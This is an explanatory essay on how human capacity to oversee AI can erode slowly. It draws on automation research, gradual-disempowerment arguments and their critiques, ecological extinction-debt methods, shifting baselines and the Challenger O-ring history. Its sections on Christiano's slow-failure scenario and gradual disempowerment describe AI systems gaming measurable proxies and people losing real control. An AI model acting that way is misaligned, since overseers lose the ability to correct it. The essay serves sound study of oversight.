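# Detecting slow erosion of human oversight of AI before the loss is locked in

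## What is oversight capacity, and how can it be lost slowly?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked up, or a recruiter looks over the applicants that a program ranked highest. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies often promise in their policies that an employee reviews every output before it reaches a customer.

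Rules of this kind ensure that somebody is present, but whether that person would catch a mistake depends on oversight capacity, the ability of people and institutions to notice when an AI system is wrong, understand why, and correct or stop it. This capacity has three parts. Reviewers need skill. Their institution needs means of control, including authority, staff, information and the power to stop a system. There must also be future reviewers to replace those who retire. All three can shrink while the job titles, the rules and the number of reviewers stay the same.

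### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what human oversight requires beyond having a person present. Its framework grew out of a 2025 seminar and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the role, train the person and fit the role into an organisation.

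One of their examples is a tool that checks CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. To catch a bleed that the tool misses, the radiologist must receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on it, she also needs permission to override the tool, the medical skill to write the correct report, an accurate grasp of the situation, and the willingness to act, which productivity targets can erode if they reward quick acceptance. The intervention also has to be feasible. If overriding the tool causes a delay that the department cannot absorb, she will seldom do it. Other people oversee the tool over longer periods. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a safety officer monitors the tool's accuracy for drift, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool.

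If any one of these conditions is missing, the radiologist still sits at her screen and signs the reports. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece, makes a similar point about the law. European data-protection regulators do not accept a token human review of an automated decision; the reviewer must have the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to weigh the data. But a law that gives someone the authority to intervene cannot guarantee that they still know when to do so.

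Most of this list concerns either the reviewer's skill (noticing, interpreting, correcting) or the institution's means of control (information, authority, a feasible way to act). The framework gives less attention to the supply of future reviewers. Gaube and colleagues raise this as an unsolved dilemma, because using AI may undermine the expertise that overseers need, so organisations have to invest in maintaining it. Supply should be listed separately because it changes more slowly than the other conditions. A hospital with excellent radiologists and no trainees would meet every condition above today. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary, describes the same pattern across the economy. Today's productivity gains from AI come mainly from experts who built their judgement before AI existed, while firms hire fewer juniors because AI now does the routine work that used to train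 them.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. That is surely the right goal, but tracking harm can be a very slow way to detect a loss of capacity, so there is reason to measure capacity as well. Suppose the CT tool misses one bleed in several thousand scans. A department whose radiologists would catch that miss could, for a long time, have the same safety record as one whose radiologists would not.

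### Visible, committed and locked-in loss

An apartment block might have an old boiler that only the caretaker knows how to repair. She retires in five years, and a successor would need to train with her for three, but the owners have hired nobody. The flats are warm, every repair gets done, and a survey of the tenants would find no complaints.

Still, the block is on course to have a boiler that nobody can repair. This is a committed loss, meaning a future loss that present conditions will produce if nothing changes, but that measurements do not yet show. It is cheap to prevent for the next two years, because an apprentice who starts by then can still learn everything. Once the caretaker has gone, the owners would have to replace the whole heating system. If they cannot afford that, the loss is locked in, meaning that nobody can reverse it in the time or at the cost that those affected could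 bear. The tenants may still be warm at this point. The loss becomes visible, meaning that ordinary observation detects it, when the boiler next breaks down, perhaps two winters later.

So a loss can lock in before anyone sees it, though it doesn't have to. If the boiler had failed in the first year, while the caretaker was on holiday, the owners would have been warned with plenty of time to spare. The example also shows why committed loss is awkward to measure. Calling a loss committed is a prediction, and it could be wrong, since the caretaker might stay on.

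Switching an AI system off may not restore the old way of working. According to *AI Debris* (2026), organisations often assume that human capabilities will return once the software has gone, then find that they are short of skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in their own judgement. For whole societies, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test of permanence: people must have lost their influence over consequential decisions and must permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on machines is not enough, because people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules.

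### Where the worry comes from

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

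She gives several reasons why this goes badly. Physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level in a few moves, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target, and an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like the beginner. Operators tend to be called on to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than average. Knowledge fades too, because recall depends on frequent use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice with feedback. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing right now. Those who ran a process by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

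Monitoring is harder than it looks, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge saw a worse problem when the owners install a computer because it decides better and faster than a person. She concluded that the monitor then "has been given an impossible task", because a person cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

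Bainbridge noted that the people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had formerly run them by hand, and she reported some concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. This describes a committed loss, though she did not use the term. It was a worry rather than a finding, because she had no data that followed operators over the years. She also noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She advised giving operators a short spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She suspected that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, might need the greatest investment in training.

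In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano extended the worry from the control room to society as a whole. He describes a sudden catastrophe, "going out with a bang", and a slow one, "going out with a whimper". In the slow version, machine learning makes institutions far better at meeting goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals behind them, such as less crime. For a while people notice the gap and fix the measure. As the system grows more complicated, the fixes become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people leave those to trial and error too. Christiano thought there might be no single point at which most people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

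Such a decline may be hard to detect because the measures that should reveal it can improve as it happens. For example, a police force that optimises for few complaints can end up suppressing complaints, which improves the number that should have raised the alarm. Christiano also imagined leaders who keep their nominal authority but one day find that nobody carries out their orders. He presented all this as what could happen if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want, and he added that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

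### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

1. Economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
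2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. And the institutions need people. Wages have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so firms depend on people as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Rulers who need an educated workforce and a willing army have reason to build schools and extend rights.
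3. When AI does the work more cheaply, this need falls away. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits loses little if its citizens are unproductive, and an automated security force gives it less to fear from them. Competition pushes everyone in this direction, because firms and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.
4. Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
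5. The damage spreads. Companies turn economic power into influence over law and opinion. If the state steps in and pays an income to displaced workers, they come to depend on it just as it stops depending on them.
6. At the end people can neither command resources nor influence outcomes in any meaningful way, which leaves them without the means to reverse the process.

No step requires an AI system that malfunctions or seeks power. The best evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can be less responsive, and they buy the loyalty of elites and the military. This partly supports step 3, but rentier states still need human officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the importance of being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people.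 It is hard to test for the same reason. Their argument is a chain of incentives with historical analogies, and its strength depends on each link.

Two of their ideas apply to the narrower question of who checks an AI system. They distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich while their share of influence shrinks. In the relative case, output would grow and the usual statistics would look excellent. They also describe anticipatory disinvestment, which happens when people expect AI to take over a task, so firms stop training people for it and students stop studying it. The supply of future reviewers can therefore start to fall before any AI can do the work.

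*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a link between them. Institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, and each bypass weakens their ability to exercise judgement. Eventually people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have the expertise to contest a decision. This is a conjecture about the future, not yet supported by measurements.

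### Objections

Losing relative power need not make anyone worse off. Matthew Barnett, in a reply to the paper's announcement on 30 January 2025, gave the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence through the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, because the economy grew. Barnett thought a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might even be good from an impartial point of view.

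*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more detailed critique. It accepts that wages may vanish, but argues that some people will still own capital, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. This suggests that power would concentrate in a few hands, rather than that everyone would lose it. The critique also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement, because people can be selfish and incompetent. It estimates that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. After trying to build the strongest version of the opposing case, the author found it more convincing than expected, but still didn't consider gradual disempowerment a leading risk.

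Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become purely nominal. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the monarch no longer has a real say over them. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly and gradually, since Charles I was executed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) discusses whether laws could protect people after they have lost their bargaining power. Someone has to enforce those laws, and if the enforcer is an AI, the protection depends on whether that AI cares about people.

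The critique's most important argument about slow loss is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond as it emerges, with help from powerful AI, so most of the work can wait. This holds if the loss becomes visible while people can still reverse it, but it fails in the case of the boiler. Nobody can settle in general which case applies to AI oversight, because that depends on how long each kind of capacity takes to decay and to rebuild, and whether anyone is testing it in the meantime.

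Others will object that institutions never served people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They cite the tobacco industry's decades of influence over policy and culture, and states that seized property, and they say in a footnote that they do not claim existing systems are just or satisfy people completely. The mechanism they describe can still operate, because a weak tie between institutions and people can weaken further. The objection is a bigger problem for measurement, because without a healthy year as a baseline, it is hard to tell a decline caused by AI from one that was already under way.

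### A comparison that has to be built

Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for losses that are locked in but not yet visible. *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* (2018) explains that some species survive for a time after their habitat is destroyed, although they are already headed for extinction. No published work appears to apply the idea directly to the oversight of AI, so this section develops the comparison from the ecology.

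The most closely related concepts use metaphors from finance and software. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models the reasoning that people have left to AI as a hidden stock that builds up in calm, productive periods and causes problems in a crisis. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses "capability debt" for the weakening of the human layer that maintains complex systems. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) uses its title term for the share of a software system's behaviour that no current maintainer understands.

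That last quantity is a shortfall that already exists, and a manager could in principle find it by questioning the maintainers. Extinction debt, by contrast, consists of species that a survey would still find alive. The equivalent for oversight would be skills, powers and reviewers that pass every test now but will disappear if present conditions continue. *Cognitive Debt* comes closest to describing this, because the harm it models arrives late, but it treats skill as a single quantity, which it acknowledges is a simplification. The head of a radiology department would need to know which ability will fail and how many years remain to save it.

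## How do ecologists find extinctions that are committed but have not happened?

For a species in a damaged landscape, ecologists can sometimes estimate whether it will die out and how long it has left. They start from a model that treats the landscape as a set of patches, for example meadows separated by farmland. A species lives in some patches and is missing from others. Now and then a local population dies out, and colonists from occupied patches settle empty ones. The biologist Richard Levins published the first version in 1969. With habitat destruction added, it is a single equation:

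dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − ep

Here p is the share of all patches that the species occupies, D is the share that people have destroyed, c is the colonisation rate and e is the rate at which local populations die out. The first term gives the gains, and it contains 1 − D − p because the species can colonise only intact, unoccupied patches. The second term gives the losses. Gains and losses balance when p = 1 − D − e/c.

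### Doomed but still common

Suppose a landscape has 1,000 meadows, c is 0.1 a year and e is 0.03 a year. With no destruction, the balance point is 0.70, so a flower that follows this model grows in 700 meadows. Farmers then plough up 750 meadows at random, and the balance point falls to −0.05. Since no species can occupy a negative share of the landscape, the flower will decline until it is extinct.

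The ploughing also destroys three quarters of the flower's populations and leaves 175, so p is 0.175. A botanist who visits the 250 surviving meadows the next spring will find the flower in seven out of ten, exactly as before. It then declines, at first by 2.25% a year (0.1 × 0.075 − 0.03). As the flower becomes rarer, more of the surviving meadows are empty and open to colonisation, so the decline slows towards 0.5% a year (0.1 × 0.25 − 0.03). The growth rate never becomes positive, though someone tracking the counts could easily mistake the slowdown for stabilisation. After about 740 years, the equation leaves a single occupied meadow. In practice, bad luck would probably wipe out the last few populations sooner.

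Ecologists can't easily use the counts to tell this flower from one that will survive. If the farmers had ploughed up 650 meadows instead, the balance would be 0.05, or 50 meadows.

| Years after ploughing | Occupied meadows if 750 are lost | Occupied meadows if 650 are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 245 |
| 10 | 142 | 206 |
| 50 | 77 | 132 |
| 100 | 45 | 97 |
| 200 | 20 | 71 |
| 300 | 10 | 61 |
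| Eventually | 0 | 50 |

After ten years, the doomed flower has lost 19% of its populations and the other flower has lost 16%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a field survey.

The two cases do differ from the first day in how well the populations replace themselves. A local population lasts 33 years on average (1/e). When 750 meadows are gone, it founds at most 0.025 new populations a year, even if almost every surviving meadow is empty, or 0.83 over its lifetime. When 650 are gone, the lifetime figure is 1.17. Ovaskainen and Hanski (2003), in *Extinction threshold in metapopulation models*, note that this is the same quantity as the reproductive number of a disease, the average number of people one patient infects in a population with no immunity. Both the disease and the flower die out when that number is below one.

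This conclusion depends on accurate estimates of c and e, though. If local populations actually died out at 2.4% a year rather than 3%, the flower would survive the loss of all 750 meadows.

### Which species go, and how slowly

*Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman, May and colleagues, 1994) extended this one-species equation to many competing species and introduced the term "extinction debt" for the doomed species that are still present. In the model, strong competitors take over any patch they reach but spread slowly, while weak competitors survive by reaching empty patches first. Because strong competitors have a low c, they are the first to fall below the level at which they can persist.

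The model therefore predicts that even moderate habitat destruction eventually eliminates the dominant competitor, which may be abundant in the remaining fragments and look safe. Further destruction eliminates the other species in order from best competitor to worst. The same extra damage also eliminates more species in a landscape that is already fragmented. The predicted order has not held up well, because in many field studies the dominant competitors were the least likely to disappear. The delay is more robust, since it also appears in models that make very different assumptions.

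An ecosystem's relaxation time is how long it takes to lose the species it can no longer support. Hanski and Ovaskainen showed in 2002 that the delay is especially long for species that have fallen just below their threshold. The flower reaches its threshold when 700 meadows are lost. If farmers plough up 900, it declines by 2% a year once it is rare, halving about every 35 years. If they plough up 710, it declines by 0.1% a year and takes about 700 years to halve. A landscape with many species just past their thresholds can therefore have a large extinction debt but little visible decline.

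Ovaskainen and Hanski say the delay is also longer when a species is far from its new equilibrium, has a slow life cycle, or lives in a few large patches rather than many small ones. They regard closeness to the threshold as the most important factor.

Some field evidence supports the existence of such thresholds. Real patches differ in size and isolation, so Ovaskainen and Hanski replace the share of surviving habitat with a number calculated from the area of every patch and the distances between patches. The Glanville fritillary, a butterfly, lives in Finland's Åland Islands, where about 4,000 patches of dry meadow form networks. Many of these networks fell below the apparent threshold, and the calculated number successfully ranked networks by how much of their habitat the butterfly occupied.

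### Three ways to look for a debt

Nobody can measure c and e for every plant in a meadow, so many field studies infer a debt from counts of species. *Extinction debt* (Kuussaari, Bommarco and colleagues, 2009) reviews the methods, three of which rely on the fact that larger areas usually hold more species.

One method tests whether old habitat maps predict today's species numbers better than current maps do. For example, two meadows might each cover five hectares today, though one covered fifty in 1950 and the other has never changed. If the first has more species, some of them are probably left over from its larger past. The method assumes that species numbers were in balance with the habitat at the earlier date. It also assumes that species have not shifted their ranges much since then (Liao, Peng and Chen, 2022, *Half-millennium evidence suggests that extinction debts of global vertebrates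 started*). The method is popular because old maps are easy to find, but it can't show how many species are surplus.

Haddou, Mancy and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread extinction debts and colonization credits in United States breeding bird communities*, studied 2,880 bird communities and found that past landscapes still largely explained their present diversity. Liao and colleagues compared the current distribution of more than 16,000 species of forest mammals, amphibians and reptiles with reconstructed forest maps for every year from 1500 to 1992. The match is close and steady for maps up to the mid-19th century and then worsens, which they take as the start of a worldwide extinction debt. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the match improved over time in tropical broadleaf forests, and they concede that their method is weaker than one that uses past records of species.

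Researchers can use an old species survey to calculate the size of an extinction debt. Suppose a heath of 100 hectares held 100 species in 1930 and has since shrunk to 10 hectares. If the old survey shows that species numbers rise with the fourth root of area, 10 hectares should support 56 species. If a botanist finds 80 there today, the debt is 24. The calculation assumes that the heath was in balance in 1930, that the same relationship between species and area still holds, and that both surveys were equally thorough.

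**Stable landscapes.** Where no old survey exists, researchers can work out the relationship between habitat area and number of species from sites that have kept most of their area, then apply it to sites that have shrunk. *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants* (Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues, 2020) uses this method in the canton of Zürich, which has lost 90% of its wetlands in 150 years. The method assumes that the stable sites are in balance and otherwise resemble the shrunken ones. Researchers also differ on what counts as stable, with limits ranging from a 10% to a 40% loss of area.

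The three methods can give different results for the same place. Researchers could compare them in Dorset, in southern England, because the botanist Ronald Good had surveyed the plants at 7,575 sites there in the 1930s. All three methods showed an extinction debt in chalk and limestone grassland, which had lost about three quarters of its area around the study sites. Only the method that used Good's species records showed a debt in woodland, so without his survey the woods would have seemed to be in no danger. The county had slightly more woodland than in the 1930s because people had planted new woods, but these were scattered and did little to help the old ones, many of which had shrunk.

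### Conflicting results from Europe's grasslands

Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues (2010), in *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, examined 147 grassland remnants in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden. They measured each remnant on recent aerial photographs and on photographs mostly from the 1950s and 1960s. They then analysed the 404 plant and 76 butterfly species that depend on such grassland. They scored each habitat measure from 0 to 1 by how strongly the data supported the models that included it.

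For plants, the past area of the remnant scored 0.97 and its present area 0.54. For butterflies, past area scored 0.31 and present area almost 1. Krauss and colleagues concluded that the mostly long-lived plants still carried an extinction debt about 40 years later, while the short-lived butterflies had probably lost their surplus species already. They expect further butterfly losses, because specialised caterpillars will disappear along with the plants they eat.

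This test gives the same result whether the species in an extinction debt have already died out or there was never a debt, so the butterfly result is not enough on its own. The plant result depends on pooling all five countries. When Krauss and colleagues analysed the countries separately, only Germany showed any sign of a debt, and a weak one. They attribute this to small samples, the close correlation between past and present area, and the modest losses in some regions. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a conservation agency with 30 sites in one country could easily miss a debt.

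Smaller studies also contradict one another. In 2006 Aveliina Helm and colleagues compared shrunken Estonian grasslands with stable ones and estimated that about 40% of the plant species in the shrunken grasslands were surplus. The same year, Adriaens and colleagues found no extinction debt in Belgian grasslands that were similarly fragmented, but in 2011 Piqueray and colleagues did find one in Belgian grasslands. The 26 Estonian remnants in the five-country study, taken alone, did not show the debt that Helm's team had found.

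The results may conflict partly because the surveys differ in scale or in the species they count. Including plants that also grow well on road verges can hide the decline of those that grow only in old grassland. Whatever the reason, one negative result is weak evidence that no debt exists.

### When can a survey detect anything?

Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, estimated how long extinction debts last. They found more than a hundred field studies but could use only the 43 that contained the necessary information or allowed them to fill the gaps. These studies provided 385 observations of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants. In almost every case, extinctions lagged behind habitat loss.

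The half-life of a debt, meaning the time until half of the doomed species have gone, was longer in larger remnants. In all groups except invertebrates, it rose roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species. For birds in a remnant of 10 square kilometres, the fitted model gives a half-life of 351 years but a first extinction less than ten years after the habitat loss. In a remnant of 1,000 square kilometres, the first extinction comes after only 32 years. Extinctions come quickly at first and then slow greatly, so early losses can reveal a debt that will take centuries to complete.

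Halley and colleagues conclude that, after habitat loss, a count of species is informative only between the first and last of the resulting extinctions. Before the first, the count finds no species missing, although the debt is then at its largest. After the last, perhaps thousands of years later, the count can't show anything about the original damage because all the extinctions have already happened.

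Their figures depend on several assumptions. The model treats habitat loss as sudden, complete and permanent, with nothing living between the fragments. When the original number of species was unknown, as it often was, they assumed that each fragment had once held every species now found in any of the fragments. That number could be too high or too low.

Extinctions follow a different pattern when damage is gradual. Halley and Pimm (2023), in *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities*, simulated a sudden loss and a gradual one. They based the sudden case on birds in forest fragments near Manaus, Brazil, and the gradual case on British birds, whose numbers they assumed to fall by 15.3% a decade. In small fragments, many species vanished early, and then the losses slowed. In the gradual decline, few species vanished at first, and then the extinction rate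 rose exponentially. Those first losses can be too few to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Oversight capacity is more likely to erode gradually than to disappear suddenly, so there may be no early warning like the one a cleared forest gives.

### Disputes over the size of a debt

All three survey methods compare a community with a state of balance that hardly anyone has observed. If Dorset's heaths were still losing species in the 1930s because of drainage in the 1890s, the old survey would include species that were already bound to disappear. Researchers would then expect too many species today and underestimate the extinction debt.

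The estimated debt also depends heavily on the exponent that relates species numbers to area. In the shrunken heath example, species numbers rose with the fourth root of area, an exponent of 0.25. With an exponent of 0.15, the ten hectares should support 71 species instead of 56, and the estimated debt drops from 24 species to 9.

Some ecologists doubt that anyone should use the species-area relationship to predict extinctions. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that it overestimates them, because someone must usually destroy a larger area to remove the last individual of a species than they must search to find the first. They preferred to count the species that live only in the destroyed area. Rybicki and Hanski found in 2013 that this count leaves out species that die out soon after the destruction rather than immediately. The disagreement is largely about delayed extinctions,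 which ecologists call extinction debt.

In *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt revisited*, Loehle criticises how the 1994 paper applied its model. The model describes species that share one uniform habitat, but in real regions, larger areas often have more species because they include more kinds of habitat, such as hills and wet ground. Loehle argues that the model therefore cannot be compared directly with estimates based on area.

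The layout of the damage also affects how much reproduction falls. Loehle imagines a grid of 10,000 cells in which a solid central block of 900 has been destroyed. Only plants in the 120 surviving cells along the block's edge lose seed to it, and they lose about half their seed. Averaged over all the surviving cells, reproduction falls by 0.66%. In the model, where destruction is scattered at random, it would fall by 9%.

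But Loehle also identifies an extinction debt that a habitat map would not show. The original equation works well for pollution that lowers every species' fertility, with D as the reduction in fertility instead of the share of land destroyed. A polluted area could therefore keep all its habitat and still be on course to lose many of its species.

Montgomery, Reid and Mandrak (2021), in *Imperfect detection biases extinction‐debt assessments*, point out that the estimates also need accurate lists of species. Rare species are the easiest to overlook, and they are often the ones that may be committed to extinction.

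### Cancelling a debt

In the simple patch model, restoration works as long as any population survives. If the farmers turn 100 of the 750 ploughed meadows back into grassland, the flower recovers to 50 meadows, however rare it has become.

Real species may be harder to save, because some breed or spread poorly when they are scarce. Pack animals with few packs, for example, may not produce enough young to start new ones. *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* adds this effect to the equation and finds that restoration then has a deadline. In the main example, the species at first occupies about half of all sites and can survive as long as people destroy no more than 20% of sites. They destroy 25%, then later restore enough that only 10% remain destroyed. The species recovers if they do this within 122 units of time. If they wait 140 units, it dies out even though it still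 occupies about 6% of sites when they restore the habitat.

In the model, the deadline also gets longer as the damage approaches the critical level, so the debts that are hardest to detect leave the most time for repair. Releasing extra animals or plants can extend the deadline, but this only delays the extinction unless somebody also restores the habitat. *Scientists’ warning*, a review of threats to island species, makes the same point about protecting the survivors.

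Evidence from real landscapes is more limited. Hanski wrote in 2000 that the forests of southern Finland were not expected to support viable populations of certain species, which survived there only because extinction takes time. In his model of Finnish forest species, immediate restoration saved species that were lost if restoration came 30 years later. Near Manaus, birds continued to disappear from forest fragments for 12 years, but the losses slowed as trees grew back between the fragments. This suggests that restoration can reduce an extinction debt, but it is not a documented case of people cancelling one completely.

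### Watching for replacements

Because the number of species responds so late, some researchers check whether populations are replacing themselves. *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander* describes the typical procedure, which is to collect data on births, deaths and ages and project the population forward. This takes a lot of fieldwork and is often impractical for a species in rapid decline.

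Broekman, Hilbers and colleagues (2022), in *Time‐lagged effects of habitat fragmentation on terrestrial mammals in Madagascar*, used body weight to estimate missing population densities and growth rates for 157 species. They then simulated the population of every habitat fragment for 100 years. For 22% of the species, at least a tenth of the remaining habitat held populations too small to last. When the simulation allowed animals to move between nearby fragments, the figure fell to 2%. Projections can identify the species and places at risk, which a count of surplus species cannot, but a single assumption may change the result substantially.

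Ecologists can sometimes see that replacement is failing without using a model. In New Zealand, several birds that pollinated the shrub *Rhabdothamnus solandri* died out locally around 1870. The shrub has reproduced less ever since, but its populations persist because it grows slowly and lives for a long time. Counting seedlings or visiting birds could have revealed the problem much earlier than counting adult shrubs. Finding a committed loss therefore requires monitoring the conditions for replacement as well as the number of survivors. The same would apply to a profession with plenty of senior experts and few trainees.

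## Why do people living through a decline fail to notice it?

A count of seedlings can show early that a shrub is dying out, but nobody will pay for the count until they suspect a decline. Often nobody suspects one, because people have forgotten or never saw how common the shrub used to be.

In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists take the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. If stocks fall by 30% during each of four successive careers, every generation reports a loss of 30%, though 76% of the original stock has gone. Pauly used the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for this lowering of what people regard as normal as memory of earlier conditions fades. He wanted scientists to treat old anecdotes as evidence, such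 as a colleague's grandfather's complaint in the 1920s that bluefin tuna were getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

Shifting baseline syndrome has two forms. In generational amnesia, younger people never saw the earlier state and don't learn about it from their elders. In personal amnesia, people who did see it forget, and assume that things were always as they are now. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, note that "amnesia" implies an unconscious loss. The term therefore doesn't describe someone who knows how things used to be and chooses to accept the change.

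Old records don't help if nobody uses them. Whitehead and Hare give the example of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. Historical records document vast ecological changes there since the early 19th century, but in 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee based its restoration goals on data from the previous ten years. The goals did not include restoring fish communities.

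### How good is the evidence?

Older people often say that things used to be better, and sometimes they are wrong. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues described the evidence researchers need to identify shifting baseline syndrome. Independent data must show that the environment really changed, and researchers must be able to compare people's perceptions with those data. If younger and older people then perceive the change differently, generational amnesia is a reasonable explanation.

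Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) describes a survey in the Yorkshire village of Cherry Burton. Researchers asked 50 residents to name the three most common birds in the village in 2006 and 20 years earlier. The correct answers were wood pigeon, blackbird and starling for 2006, and wood pigeon, feral pigeon and starling for the earlier date. Older villagers did better than younger ones on the earlier date. They are unlikely to have simply known more about birds, because both groups did equally well on 2006.

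The evidence for personal amnesia is weaker. Of the 50 villagers, 36% named the same three birds for both periods. But the correct lists differ by only one bird, so a villager could give this answer by missing a single change. Villagers who were small children 20 years earlier also had little to forget.

The largest collection of evidence is *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024). It covers 73 studies that compared how people of different ages or levels of experience perceived the environment. Soga and Gaston could classify 64 of the 77 measures in these studies, and in 55 of those the older people held the higher baseline. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers listed over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest did. Other studies found almost no difference.

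Soga and Gaston used vote counting, which counts each measure equally, regardless of the study's size or quality or the result's statistical significance. The studies scored 2 out of 5 for quality on average. Including the 13 unclear measures lowers the share showing higher baselines among older people from 86% to 71%. Journals may also have been less likely to publish studies that found no effect of age. No study followed the same people over time, and most lacked precise records of past conditions, so some older people may have remembered a decline that didn't happen. Soga and Gaston think this had little effect, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse.

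Some of the studies asked people how much the environment had changed, which measures their baselines only indirectly. A fisher with 40 years at sea has had longer to see change than one with five, so the two could give different answers even if neither had forgotten anything.

About 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers. People who check AI systems may have more in common with conservation managers, who work with data and set targets. For a 2021 study, researchers interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. Experience had no significant effect on any of their answers about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. Perhaps regular bird counts give newcomers and veterans the same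 information. If so, a profession that keeps good records and consults them may be fairly well protected, though the Dogger Bank shows that having the records isn't enough.

### How an organisation's standards drift

An organisation can lose its baseline within a few years, while the same people still work there. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board, because the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters had failed. The sociologist Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, explains how, over several years, NASA had come to accept O-ring damage, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance.

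The engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a booster first came back with damaged rings, they treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and decided that the shuttle was safe to fly because a second ring would back up the first. That decision became a precedent. They judged later damage partly by what they had already accepted, and the limit of acceptable risk moved a little each time, in steps that each looked unimportant.

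The engineers carried on despite further warnings. After a repair, several flights came back undamaged, which suggested that the problem was solved. The worst damage so far followed three very cold nights in January 1985, but the engineers couldn't show that cold was the cause, and they thought such weather was unlikely to return. By the middle of that year, the rings were eroding on every flight. This reassured the engineers, because they had started positioning the rings in a new way and expected it to cause some erosion.

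People often apply Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", to staff who break a safety rule so often that breaking it becomes normal. The paper *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* describes hospital staff who skip safety steps, see no harm result, and come to treat the shortened procedure as standard. But Vaughan found that NASA managers had followed every rule for launch decisions. The deviation was in the hardware, which no longer performed as its designers had predicted. An auditor who checked only whether managers followed the rules would have found nothing wrong.

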